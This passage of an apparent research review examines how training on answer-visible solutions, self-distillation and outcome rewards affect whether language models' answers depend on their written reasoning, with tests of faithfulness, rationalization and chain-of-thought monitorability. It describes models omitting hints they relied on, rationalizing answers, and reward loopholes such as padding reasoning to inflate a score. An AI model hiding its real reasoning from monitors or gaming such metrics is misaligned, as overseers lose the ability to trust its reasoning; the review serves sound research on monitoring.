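Both sets would be rated equally good if paths were labeled by their final answers, yet training on one barely changed the model and training on the other severely degraded its performance. The subject was mathematics in both cases, so a gap between training and test topics can't explain the difference. This makes Peng and colleagues' explanation for their own result more plausible, although their data can't confirm it.

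The responses differed in another respect. Those written from the question alone averaged about 12,000 tokens, and those written with the solution about 2,000. Kim and colleagues argue that the important loss was of expressed doubt, which they count with ten words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively". On 100 problems that the model found hard, they varied what it could see:

| In the prompt besides the question | Accuracy (%) | Tokens | Words of doubt |
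|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The solution's final write-up | 78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response written earlier from the full solution | 95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, with its thinking | 98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The shorter text explains much of the drop in doubt words, but their rate also fell, from about 14 per 1,000 tokens with nothing extra in the prompt to about 5 with the full solution. The final write-up (second row) contains the answer and more than doubled the model's accuracy, but the model still wrote almost as much and expressed doubt almost as often. Apparently, the model shifts from exploration to brisk justification when it has a complete line of thought to compress, not when it merely sees the answer.

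Models often write words like "wait" just before abandoning a bad idea, though the words add nothing to the calculation itself. To test whether losing them does harm, Kim and colleagues trained the model with ordinary outcome rewards but gave each of these words negative credit, even in correct solutions. The model wrote shorter responses and became less accurate, though its accuracy fell less than after training with a visible solution. An earlier paper by largely the same team, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), trained four models on 800 of their own responses with the expressions of doubt suppressed. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell in all four, and the DeepSeek model dropped from 50 to 30 percent. Both experiments support the idea that doubt is useful, but neither fully separates its effect from that of length, since a model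 that never reconsiders also writes less.

The trained model learns to proceed as though every step were certain. If it confidently follows a wrong step to a wrong answer, it is reasoning step by step, but badly. It is not rationalizing, because unlike the writer of the training text, it does not know the answer and so has no settled answer to justify.

### A teacher that has read the solution

In the methods so far, a model that could see the answer wrote the training text. On-policy self-distillation has the student write the text blind and lets the answer in through the grading. The student, the model in training, attempts the problem from the question alone. A second copy of the same model, the teacher, has a reference solution in its prompt. It reads the student's attempt and, at each position, gives its own probabilities for the next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities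 toward the teacher's by reducing

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{KL}\Big( p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y^*, z_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, z_{<t}) \Big)$$

where x is the question, y* is the solution, z is the student's attempt of T tokens, and KL is a distance between two sets of probabilities that equals zero when they agree. (Some versions swap the two sides.) Each token becomes more likely if the teacher rates it higher than the student does, and less likely otherwise.

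HCAPO, described earlier, also scores a model's own actions with the outcome in the prompt, but it only adjusts the credit those actions receive, while a self-distillation teacher also supplies alternatives. Self-distillation is attractive because it gives feedback on every token and needs no larger model. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of the field, Robert and Qader (2026) report that the method in the founding paper matched GRPO on mathematics with one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens.

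They also describe what the teacher's signal measures. For a token a that the student wrote, it is

$$\log \frac{p(a \mid x, y^*, z_{<t})}{p(a \mid x, z_{<t})}$$

This signal has the same form as the hindsight ratio h/π, except that it depends on one solution instead of on success in general. Like the labels from tree search, it can be negative for the step 10 − 4 = 6 just because the reference solution for the Game of 24 puzzle opens with 13 − 9 = 4. Words of doubt such as "wait" also get a negative signal, because a writer who already has the solution has little reason to use them.

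### What a student without the solution can match

Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove a limit on what the student can learn from such a teacher. Let s be everything the student can see, r the solution that only the teacher can see, and q the teacher's probabilities. The student that comes closest to the teacher on average uses

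$$p^*(a \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{r \mid s}\big[ q(a \mid s, r) \big]$$

and a loss of I(a; r | s) remains, which is the information that the solution gives about the next token beyond what the student already knows.

Suppose two routes to an answer are equally common in the solutions, and the teacher always takes the one it has seen. The student matches the teacher best by choosing each route half the time, which leaves a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. This does no harm because both routes work. But suppose the teacher states the final answer at once, and the student can't tell which of ten possible answers is right. The student then matches the teacher best by stating each answer a tenth of the time, so it learns to commit early to a guess.

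If each training question comes with only one solution, the student could get around the limit by memorizing which solution goes with which question. That would lower the loss without helping on new problems.

Hossain and colleagues cut off attempts by Qwen3 models at various points and let the teacher or the student continue, to see where the teacher's advantage lies. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the teacher reached the correct answer on 77 percent of the attempts that had originally failed, and the student on 37 percent. On attempts that had originally succeeded, the figures were 99 and 95 percent. So the teacher helps most on failed attempts, where it also relies most on information the student lacks. A teacher that saw only the final answer still succeeded on 61 percent of the failed attempts, so part of its advantage came from knowing the answer.

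About 70 percent of the training attempts did not reach a right answer, mostly because they hit the length limit first. Standard self-distillation raised average accuracy on three competitions by 3.05 points for the smallest model, 1.98 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, and only 0.14 points for the 8-billion-parameter model.

### Students that cite a solution they do not have

Student models sometimes copy the way a teacher writes when it is consulting a source. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 students with teachers that saw a full solution, a plan of the solution, or a list of subproblems. When tested with only the question, the students wrote phrases such as "the given solution", even though the prompt contained no solution.

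The extra information made the teachers far better at solving problems and the students slightly worse:

| What the teacher saw | Problems the teacher solved within 8 tries (%) | Student's score on AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 76.4 | 66 (reported baseline) |
| Full solution | 95.9 | 56 |
| Plan of the solution | 99.4 | 56 |
| Subproblems | 99.2 | 63 |

The drop from 66 to 56 percent is about three problems, and Robert and Qader warn that two runs of the same model on this kind of exam can differ by up to 15 points. The phrases about a given solution are harder to attribute to chance.

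Du and colleagues also examined the teacher's signal directly. About 3 percent of the tokens accounted for more than half of the total disagreement between teacher and student. At points of strong disagreement, they had the teacher continue the student's text. Within 16 tokens, its continuations contained 64 recognizable attempts to correct an error and 507 explicit references to the private material. This teacher received the solution as a diagram of linked steps and may have mentioned it more often because the format was unusual, so the ratio of references to corrections might be lower for ordinary text. The result still suggests that a strong signal from an informed teacher is often a poor guide to what the student did wrong.

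### Narrow and varied training problems

In Kim and colleagues' tests, self-distillation with the full solution in the teacher's prompt cut the DeepSeek model's score on AIME 2024 by about 40 percent, while GRPO raised it from 54.7 to 56.0 percent. Removing the solution's thinking from the prompt made the drop smaller. Updating the teacher along with the student made it larger, because each generation then learned from a more confident teacher.

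The same method had improved accuracy and shortened responses in chemistry and programming. Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast with mathematics to the variety of problems. The chemistry set contained 2,400 questions of only six types, and the programming set used the same 131 problems for training and testing. The mathematics set had about 14,000 different problems, and the tests used problems outside that set.

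They checked this by varying the number of training problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation learned quickly and made responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO even on the training problems. On unfamiliar competition problems, performance dropped most for the students trained on the fewest problems. Exploration is unnecessary on types of problems the model already knows how to solve, so training that removes it seems purely beneficial until the model is tested on different ones.

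Robert and Qader's review adds that the effect depends on the model. In work by Kaur and colleagues, a visible solution lowered the accuracy of models that think at length by up to 17 percent in relative terms, but helped ordinary instruction-following models. The review also reports that Nicolicioiu and colleagues raised the share of problems Qwen3-8B solved on a single try from 71.9 to 73.4 percent, but the share it solved at least once in 16 tries fell from 83.6 to 78.5 percent. The model had become more reliable with the approaches it used most, but had lost some of the others.

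### How much the solution contributes

A gain from self-distillation does not prove that the student learned anything from the solution. Qwen3 models can write a long block of thinking before they respond, and developers can switch this off. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026), an audit from Meta, found the largest gains when the teacher had thinking switched on and the student had it switched off. The researchers then took the solution away from the teacher and changed nothing else. After 100 updates, students scored higher when the teacher lacked the solution, by 15.2 points with 4 billion parameters and 8.6 points with 8 billion. With 1.7 billion, the 1.4-point lead was within the range of chance.

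Most of that gain apparently came from passing on a way of thinking the model already had. Hossain and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. In their smallest model, the thinking format accounted for 55 percent of the difference between teacher and student, and the content of the solution for 30 percent.

The audit also tested whether a teacher that has the solution can tell good steps from bad. On hard problems that the models had failed to solve in 12 attempts, seeing the solution raised the teacher's success rate from below 3 percent to between 41 and 64 percent. A third of the confirmed improvements closely reproduced the solution. But when the researchers showed the teacher a partial attempt containing an error, it detected the error only 13 to 26 percent of the time. Its disagreement with the student was also barely larger on wrong attempts than on right ones. A teacher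 with the solution can skip past a mistake and continue correctly, so the steps still need to be checked.

InT, described in the previous section, avoids part of this problem by having the model locate the first error and correct it. Qiu and Agarwal tested a similar idea by training student models on verified corrections written with the solution in view. The students became better at predicting the corrections but did not recover from errors more reliably. The test used only 20 to 25 held-out questions, most of which the models could already solve.

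When teacher and student both think at length, the only difference between them at the start is that the teacher sees the solution, so any change must come from the solution. Under these conditions, standard self-distillation lowered the Qwen3 models' accuracy by 1.9 to 3.6 points after 100 updates, while a corrected version called Purified raised it by 0.7 to 1.9 points. This small gain is the clearest evidence that a visible solution can help at all.

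### Remedies for informed teachers

The correction in Purified removes the part of the signal that comes from the answer alone. Robert and Qader explain that the method also computes what the model would predict if it saw the answer but not the problem. These predictions can't come from working on the question, so the method discounts them, and the trained model still uses words of doubt.

Du and colleagues limit what the teacher sees. They divide each solution into checkpoints and show the teacher only those that the student has already reached, plus the next ones. At points of strong disagreement, they also measure how surprising the teacher's continuation is to the student. With L for this surprise and β for a preferred level, the signal gets the weight

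$$w = \frac{L}{\beta}\, e^{\,1 - L/\beta}$$

The weight is 1 when L equals β and falls toward zero on both sides, because the student learns little from a continuation it would have predicted, and a very surprising one probably relies on the private solution. In the paper's audit, 91 percent of the most surprising continuations relied on it. The full method raised the share of competition problems solved within eight tries to 72.5 percent, 6.7 percentage points more than standard self-distillation.

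Other teams change what kind of information the teacher gets. In a comparison that Robert and Qader cite, students whose teacher was given a critique of their own errors were 5.3 points more accurate than students whose teacher was given the reference solution. Robert and Qader propose that private information helps when the student could have reconstructed it from the information it has. A plan or an error message often meets this condition, but a bare final answer does not. This rule fits most of the results, though Du and colleagues' students did no better with a plan than with a full solution.

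Hossain and colleagues instead change which attempts the teacher grades. Their method, OASIS, samples eight attempts at each problem, discards those that don't reach the right answer, and applies the teacher's signal to the shortest one left. The teacher is usually given one of the student's failed attempts rather than a written solution. OASIS raised accuracy by 3.2 to 3.8 points at all three model sizes, including the largest, where standard self-distillation had produced almost no gain. It uses the known answer only to decide which attempts count, so it is again relying on a path label.

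## Whether training on outcomes weakens the link between steps and answers

An outcome reward gives every step of a successful attempt the same credit, whatever the step contributed. This makes it the most similar well-studied training signal to a path label, and several teams have measured how it changes the extent to which answers depend on written steps. The main difference is that with an outcome reward, a checker confirms the answer, whereas in Chain of Preference Optimization (CPO), the model's own ratings determine the chosen path.

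Nobody appears to have published the same measurement for a model trained on path preferences from a search tree. Zhang and colleagues tested CPO only for accuracy, word overlap and speed. The method in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) would suit such a test because it takes one pair of steps from each level of a search tree that stores estimates of future reward. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) uses the same kind of preference loss to make reasoning more faithful, but its pairs contrast correct reasoning with counterfactual or irrelevant reasoning, so the label depends on what the steps state, not on a search.

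### Causal importance and sufficiency

The fullest measurements come from Yu and colleagues, who use two scores. One is causal importance, the average shift in the probability of the model's answer when they cut its reasoning short. With $p_k$ for that probability after k of the T tokens and $p_T$ for the probability after all of them, the formula is

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(p_k \,\|\, p_T\big), \qquad \text{JS}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

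M is the average of the distributions P and Q. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, the original answer and any other answer.

Suppose a model gives its eventual answer a probability of 0.1 until it has written 80 percent of its reasoning, and 0.95 from then on. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence between those values is about 0.62, so the causal importance is 0.8 × 0.62, or about 0.50. If the probability is 0.95 from the first word, the causal importance is zero.

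To measure sufficiency (SR), Yu and colleagues delete the answer wherever it appears in the reasoning. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then works out the answer from the remaining text twice, once with the question and once without it. The SR for a task is the share of questions on which the two answers agree.

When a model rationalizes with correct steps, those steps can have high sufficiency and no causal importance. If the model finds (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24 immediately and then writes that it will multiply 13 − 9 = 4 by 10 − 4 = 6, a reader can get 24 from the text alone, even though the model didn't use the text to find it. Sufficiency is also a lenient score, because the reader may fill in missing steps.

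### Results on 40 tasks

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B separately on each of 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection that includes small sudokus, letter counting and shortest paths. They used GRPO with 20,000 examples per task, eight attempts per question and at most 1,024 tokens of reasoning. They chose tasks that the untrained model sometimes solved.

Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. At the end of training, 18 tasks had a causal importance below 0.1. The answer's dependence on the steps held steady or grew on about half the tasks, so outcome training did not always weaken the link.

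The printed examples show changes in both directions. On a matrix mirroring and cropping task, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate matrices. On a geometry task, it began writing out slopes, line equations and the point where the lines meet, and both scores rose. In the most extreme case, on a number puzzle with inequality signs called futoshiki, another model, Llama 3.2 3B, ended training with "reasoning process here" as its whole reasoning, a placeholder copied from the prompt.

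The earlier comparison with models trained to answer directly suggests why this happens. Training with reasoning gave no advantage on tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, but an 18-point lead on the others. The model apparently stopped relying on its reasoning text mainly on tasks where that text did little to improve its answers.

Gains in accuracy predict these changes poorly. Across tasks, their rank correlation was 0.17 with changes in causal importance, which is within the range of chance, and 0.57 with changes in sufficiency. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Sufficiency fell on 63 percent of the other tasks.

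That boundary isn't sharp, however. When Yu and colleagues repeated the training on the hardest level of the MATH dataset, accuracy rose from 0.11 to 0.56, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. This appendix result deserves more prominence because developers use outcome rewards most often in mathematics. Puzzles about matrices and letters may be unusually easy for models to learn to solve without writing out steps.

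### Starting levels and expert examples

Tasks that scored higher before training tended to score higher afterward. The rank correlation between scores before and after training was 0.62 for sufficiency, compared with the 0.40 already mentioned for causal importance. Other factors may have affected the final scores, and neither correlation shows that a task's starting score caused its final one.

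An experiment with expert examples is better evidence. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which both scores had ended near zero and had OpenAI's o3-mini write solutions as if teaching a student. They trained Qwen2.5 3B to imitate between 2 and 512 of these solutions, without the final answers, and then applied the usual outcome reward. The approximate scores at the end were:

| Expert examples | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
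|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Both scores fell during outcome training without examples, but with examples they stayed high or rose further under the same reward, even when there had been only two. Accuracy levelled off at about 0.3 without examples and reached between 0.5 and 0.63 with the larger sets.

o3-mini wrote these solutions from the question alone, unlike the answer-visible ones in the previous section. They gave the model a habit of writing out intermediate results, and the outcome reward did not remove it. But they may also have taught the model a method that works. If written steps lead to more right answers, the reward would reinforce them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of habit from that of usefulness.

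### Rewarding dependence directly

Yu and colleagues also added either score to the reward, with no expert examples:

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \beta \cdot \text{CIR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha \cdot \text{SR}$$

Causal importance was estimated from ten cuts instead of one after every token, to save computation. Rewarding one score generally raised the other, and final accuracy stayed close to that of the outcome reward alone. Three more runs with the causal importance reward confirmed this, although early progress was faster with the outcome reward alone.

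A model could raise its sufficiency score just by copying the question into its reasoning. Yu and colleagues therefore computed a stricter score after also deleting paraphrases of the question, and it still improved. The reasoning contained more concrete steps and explicit calculations.

The causal importance reward has its own loophole. The score rises if the full reasoning makes the model surer of its answer, but also if the model gets worse at answering when its reasoning is cut short. Since accuracy hardly changed, some of the increase may have come from worse answers from shortened reasoning. The model would then depend more on its steps without solving more problems, though that dependence would still be useful to someone who reads the steps to check the model.

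*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, October 2026) describes a related remedy that needs no correct answers. It adds a stage of training that maximizes the mutual information between the reasoning and the output, meaning how much a reader can learn about either one from the other. In three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately degraded, this training restored most or all of what a reader could learn from the reasoning. It also made consequential reasoning more common in undegraded models. Mutual information alone wouldn't guarantee consequential reasoning, because the steps and the answer can carry the same information when both come from a decision the model has already made.

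### Checking after the answer has appeared

Models that reason at length often continue after they have found the answer. In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) located the first sentence of each attempt at which a program could extract the right answer. They counted words of checking and verification before and after that point while training Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO.

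Accuracy rose during training, and so did checking, both before and after the answer appeared. Among attempts at the same question, successful ones also repeated their answer more often than unsuccessful ones. Wei and colleagues attribute this to uniform credit, since sentences after the answer receive the same positive credit as those that led to it. A slight association between success and repetition can therefore grow into a habit.

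This explanation is incomplete. If the model would succeed whether it stopped or kept checking, both choices earn the same credit, so on average the reward favours neither. A more likely cause is that checking before the answer appears catches mistakes. The same parameters control checking throughout the text, so a model that learns to check more where it helps may also check more where it doesn't.

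Late checking can also make causal importance look lower than it is. In the example above, the score was 0.50 because the answer became likely after 80 percent of the text. If the model then doubles the length of its text by checking the answer without changing it, the score drops to 0.25, even though the answer depends on the earlier steps just as much. This effect probably doesn't explain Yu and colleagues' results, because longer reasoning in their data tended to have higher causal importance. It could matter more for models that write thousands of tokens.

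Wei and colleagues' remedy makes the path label finer. When a successful attempt continues long after reaching the answer, they make a copy that stops soon after the answer appears and confirm that it still gives the right answer. The copy scores 1, the original scores 0 and a wrong attempt scores −1. They exclude the original's shared opening from the update, so the lower score does not penalize necessary steps. Models trained this way produced shorter reasoning, mostly by writing less after finding the answer, and stayed as accurate in mathematics, science and programming.

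### Better reasoning that matters less

*Of Chains and Gains* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates how useful a model's reasoning is from how much the model relies on it, two things that accuracy combines. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL models to look at a picture, write about its quality and then score it. The reward depended on agreement with human ratings, either in the score itself or in the ranking of pairs of images.

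To test reliance, they replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning it had written about a different image, and let it score the original picture. The figures below are rank correlations with human ratings on one set of test images:

| Model | Own reasoning, actual image | Swapped reasoning, actual image | Swapped reasoning, other image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained | 0.601 | 0.053 | 0.598 |
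| 7B, score reward | 0.893 | 0.809 | 0.355 |
| 7B, ranking reward | 0.931 | 0.920 | 0.108 |
| 32B, untrained | 0.576 | −0.038 | 0.584 |
| 32B, score reward | 0.819 | 0.393 | 0.667 |

The untrained models followed the swapped text and practically ignored the picture. After training, the smaller model mostly followed the picture. The larger one was in between, and its scores agreed with the swapped text more closely than before training, presumably because the text had become more informative.

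Training on scores improved the reasoning itself. When the untrained 7B model scored images using the trained model's reasoning, its correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.876. But the trained 7B model did almost as well with the untrained model's reasoning (0.879) as with its own (0.893). At 32B, giving the trained model the untrained model's reasoning lowered its correlation from 0.819 to 0.659, so the larger model still depended on its better reasoning.

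The untrained models had not needed the content of their reasoning either. When Li and colleagues replaced the reasoning with filler tokens or shuffled its words, the scores of trained and untrained models barely changed. An untrained model seems to follow a clear but wrong description when it has one and rely on the picture otherwise. Training made the model harder to mislead, so its answers depended less on its reasoning, but this is hardly a loss of quality.

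The trained models still responded somewhat to the text. With the score reward, the share of images whose score moved toward the other image's quality rose from 71 to 85 percent at 7B, but the shifts were too small to change the overall ranking much.

Li and colleagues also showed that the reward strengthens whatever predicts a good score. They added a neutral sentence to the prompt once for most poor images and eight times for most good ones. The model learned to use prompt length, and its correlation fell from 0.891 to 0.594 when they reversed the pattern at test time.

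### Planted errors

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) also tests models by swapping in false text. Jia and Mu took problems a model had answered correctly, changed one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. Gemma 2 9B followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of cases on grade-school mathematics, 22.3 percent on general knowledge and 40.9 percent on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The share was 64.5 percent when they inserted wrong numbers into multistep arithmetic.

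So dependence grows as a task becomes harder for the model. Jia and Mu found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, which was less accurate than Gemma and followed errors more often. By this logic, outcome training can reduce dependence by making a task easier for the model. But the results on MATH show that dependence need not fall if the model improves by writing more useful steps.

A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason at length, followed planted errors less often than Llama on all three sets. On the harder tasks, it followed them in 16.8 percent of cases, compared with 65.5 percent for Llama. Some of this difference is probably due to open self-correction, since such models often stop to check their work. But human annotators classed many of the apparent corrections as silent bypasses, in which the model carried on as if the error weren't there.

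Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, compared versions of the same model before and after outcome training. They started the model's reasoning with a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. They counted a response as faithful if the argument changed the model's position and the rest of the response was consistent, with any change of mind explained. The share of faithful responses, in percent, was:

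| Training | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.33 | 65.87 |
| Imitation of worked solutions | 60.05 | 61.38 |
| Outcome rewards only | 58.74 | – |
| Imitation, then outcome rewards | 46.32 | 50.93 |

Adding outcome rewards after imitation lowered the share by 14 points in one family and 10 in the other, while outcome rewards alone made almost no difference. Of the results here, these falls look most like direct evidence that outcome training weakens the link, but they may partly come from models getting better at spotting the flawed argument. Under the definition, a model that openly rejects that argument and returns to its original answer counts as unfaithful because it has not changed its position.

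### Faithfulness that rises and then levels off

Chen, Benton and colleagues reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) that the faithfulness of written reasoning improves early in outcome training and then levels off, a pattern that comparing models only before and after training would miss. Jia and Mu also cite that paper as finding that when trained models rely on a hint, they mention it less than 20 percent of the time.

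Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tracked the same pattern through 800 steps of training in Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They inserted hints into questions and had another model judge from the reasoning whether the hint had influenced the answer. Their score multiplies the share of influenced answers that the monitor correctly flags by the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly leaves unflagged. A monitor that decided by coin flip would score 0.25.

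Training on mathematics raised the score by as much as 0.11 in the first 300 steps, but the score then fell by 0.04 from its peak. Training on a mixture of subjects raised it by 0.15 and then by another 0.09. Xiong and colleagues measured the early gain at its highest point, so chance inflates that gain and makes the later one look smaller. The levelling off is probably real but less abrupt than it looks from these figures.

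The score also depended on the choice of training problems. The smaller model averaged 0.39 after training on mathematics problems it could usually solve, and 0.21 after training on ones it usually failed. Similarly, Ran-Milo and colleagues found that a model trained to follow chains learned little when all the training problems were hard. Training on data that tested whether the model followed precise instructions, such as format constraints, raised the score most reliably.

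It is less clear whether answers came to depend more on the reasoning. Xiong and colleagues found that models with higher monitorability scores paid more attention to the question and, in many cases, less attention to the reasoning when they wrote the answer. They warn that such reasoning could be a rationalization that looks faithful. But attention is only a rough sign of influence. In a more direct test, they altered the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and checked whether the answer followed. On most tasks, the Qwen model's results on this test rose and fell with its monitorability score, which suggests that its answers depended more on the reasoning when the score was higher.

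### Sounder steps and necessary steps

These results are mostly compatible with the theorem from Wen and colleagues that outcome rewards favour correct reasoning. They measured whether the reasoning was correct, not whether the answer depended on it. A model's steps can become more sound while its answers depend on them less, as happened with the image-rating models.

Within the first 20 steps of their training run, the model became noticeably better at reaching right answers by correct reasoning on unfamiliar competition problems. On hard training questions, which the untrained model had failed in all 64 attempts, the reward then raised the share of right answers faster than the share of those answers with correct reasoning.

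The subject matter probably explains much of the remaining difference. Wen and colleagues trained on mathematics, where Yu and colleagues also found that the reasoning became more complete and more important. The reasoning decayed on puzzles that a model can learn to solve directly, where correct and flawed reasoning lead to the right answer about equally often. This violates the assumption behind the theorem.

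### Larger models

Most of these experiments used small models. In Yu and colleagues' study, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model ended with low causal importance and low sufficiency on most tasks. With 7 billion parameters, causal importance still fell close to zero on some tasks, but sufficiency generally rose. The difference between sizes was clearer in the image-rating models, where the 32-billion-parameter model kept much more of its dependence than the 7-billion-parameter model.

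Han and colleagues tested models with up to 120 billion parameters and found no consistent effect of size on faithfulness. Faithfulness rose from 42 to 73 percent between the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, though one task on which the smaller model often wrote no reasoning lowered its score. Faithfulness fell from 32 to 28 percent between the 20- and 120-billion-parameter versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss. These comparisons don't isolate size, because developers may train the versions differently.

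The evidence from the largest models comes from OpenAI. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced tests of how well a monitor can detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, reports that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability in the frontier models of the time, and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. These results are reassuring for anyone who reads the reasoning to catch misbehaviour, but they don't settle whether the answers depend on the steps, because text can reveal what a model is doing without contributing to the answer.

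### The results and the three positions

The three positions made different predictions about four situations, and there is now some evidence on each:

| Situation | What happened | Position that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Task doesn't need written steps | Dependence fell on many puzzles and in image rating | Rationalization or undetermined |
| Task needs written steps | Dependence rose on hard mathematics | Stepwise reasoning or undetermined |
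| Model starts out using its steps more | The difference partly persisted | Undetermined |
| Extra reward for steps that affect the answer | Dependence rose and accuracy hardly changed | Undetermined |

The view that labels leave the role of reasoning undetermined fits every row, but it was also the hardest to contradict. It allows dependence to rise or fall where a model doesn't need its steps, so no result in that row could have counted against it. The other two positions were easier to contradict, and the simplest version of each has failed at least once. The dependence of answers on steps did not stay low in hard mathematics and did not grow in easy puzzles.

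The rows about need are also weaker evidence than they look, because Yu and colleagues sorted the puzzles only after training. In a stricter test, researchers would estimate the value of written steps for each task before training and use that estimate to predict whether dependence will rise or fall. They would also have to measure dependence several times, because a task that needs written steps at the start of training may no longer need them at the end.

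## What tests for rationalization can and cannot detect

Much of the evidence that answers don't depend on written steps comes from experiments in which researchers remove or change part of a model's reasoning and the model still gives the same answer. Rationalization would explain this result, but so would two milder habits, redundancy and checking.

Suppose a model calculates (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) and answers 24. Its text is redundant if two parts give the same information. If it writes 13 − 9 = 4 and later repeats that the first bracket is 4, it can lose either line and still use the other. The model is checking its answer if it already has one but would change it if further work gave a different result. Repeating the calculation will usually give 24 again, so removing the check usually doesn't change the answer. A model that rationalizes would keep 24 whatever its steps showed.

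Researchers use three main kinds of test:

| Test | What stays the same | What a positive result implies | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short and demand an answer | The question and the text before the cut | If the final answer appears early, the model could reach it without the rest | The early answer may be a guess, or one the model was still ready to change |
| Alter a step | The question and the earlier text, sometimes the later text too | If the answer changes, it depended on that step | If it doesn't change, another step may have done the same work, or the model may have noticed the error |
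| Read the answer from internal activity | Everything, since the researcher only observes | The activity carries information about the eventual answer | The model may not be using that information |

### Answers before the reasoning

In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions before reasoning and again after each step. Most of the questions came from areas such as common sense, where earlier work had found that written reasoning helps little. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which learn by imitating its reasoning, ended with a different answer than they started with in 65 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24 percent for models that had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning.

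The accuracy figures in the appendix make it harder to conclude that reasoning guides the distilled models while the other models mostly justify answers they would have given anyway. On commonsense questions with five options, the distilled models scored 19 or 20 percent without reasoning, which is chance level. A model whose first answer is a guess among five options will change it about 80 percent of the time, whatever its reasoning is like. The 32-billion-parameter distilled model scored 19 percent, while an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model of the same size scored 87 percent. The distilled model probably knew many of the answers but couldn't give them immediately.

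Despite their low average, the models trained with reinforcement learning also varied widely between tasks. Reasoning changed QwQ-32B's accuracy by only 3 points on commonsense questions, but raised it from 40 to 93 percent on analytical puzzles from the US law school admission test. So an early answer on an easy question is no evidence that the same model ignores its reasoning steps on a hard one.

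Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tracked the model's confidence in its final answer from step to step. They warn that unchanging confidence doesn't prove rationalization, since a model may consider the alternatives and return to its first choice. They also planted cues, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. The smaller distilled models often became more confident in the suggested option as they reasoned, without ever mentioning the cue. QwQ-32B was confident in that option from the start, even when it credited the cue. As in the loan experiment, reasoning steps can help produce an answer while omitting the reason for it. A model can also state the reason honestly in steps that contribute little to the answer.

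### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, designed a test that deals with some redundancy. They change the numbers in one step by small random amounts and measure how far the probability of the model's original answer moves. They do this twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. With y* for the original answer, C for the earlier steps, s for the step, and a prime for an altered version, the score is

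$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big( \big|P(y^* \mid C, s) - P(y^* \mid C, s')\big| + \big|P(y^* \mid C', s) - P(y^* \mid C', s')\big| \Big)$$

The first difference measures whether the step is necessary for the answer, and the second measures whether the step can lead to the answer when the earlier text is unreliable. Suppose the bracket calculation ends with a check, 4 × 6 = 24. With the earlier steps intact, altering the check changes nothing, so the first difference is zero. With the earlier numbers altered, a model that uses the check might answer 24 with probability 0.7 if the check is correct and 0.1 if it isn't. The second difference is then 0.6, and the score, which averages the two, is 0.30. If the model ignores the check, the score is zero, and Zhao and colleagues call the step decorative.

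On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60 percent of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, so altering them changed the probability by an average of at most half a percentage point. The share was about 35 percent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 percent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. High and low scores alternated within the same solution. On harder competition problems, only 6.4 percent of the steps from a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored above 0.3.

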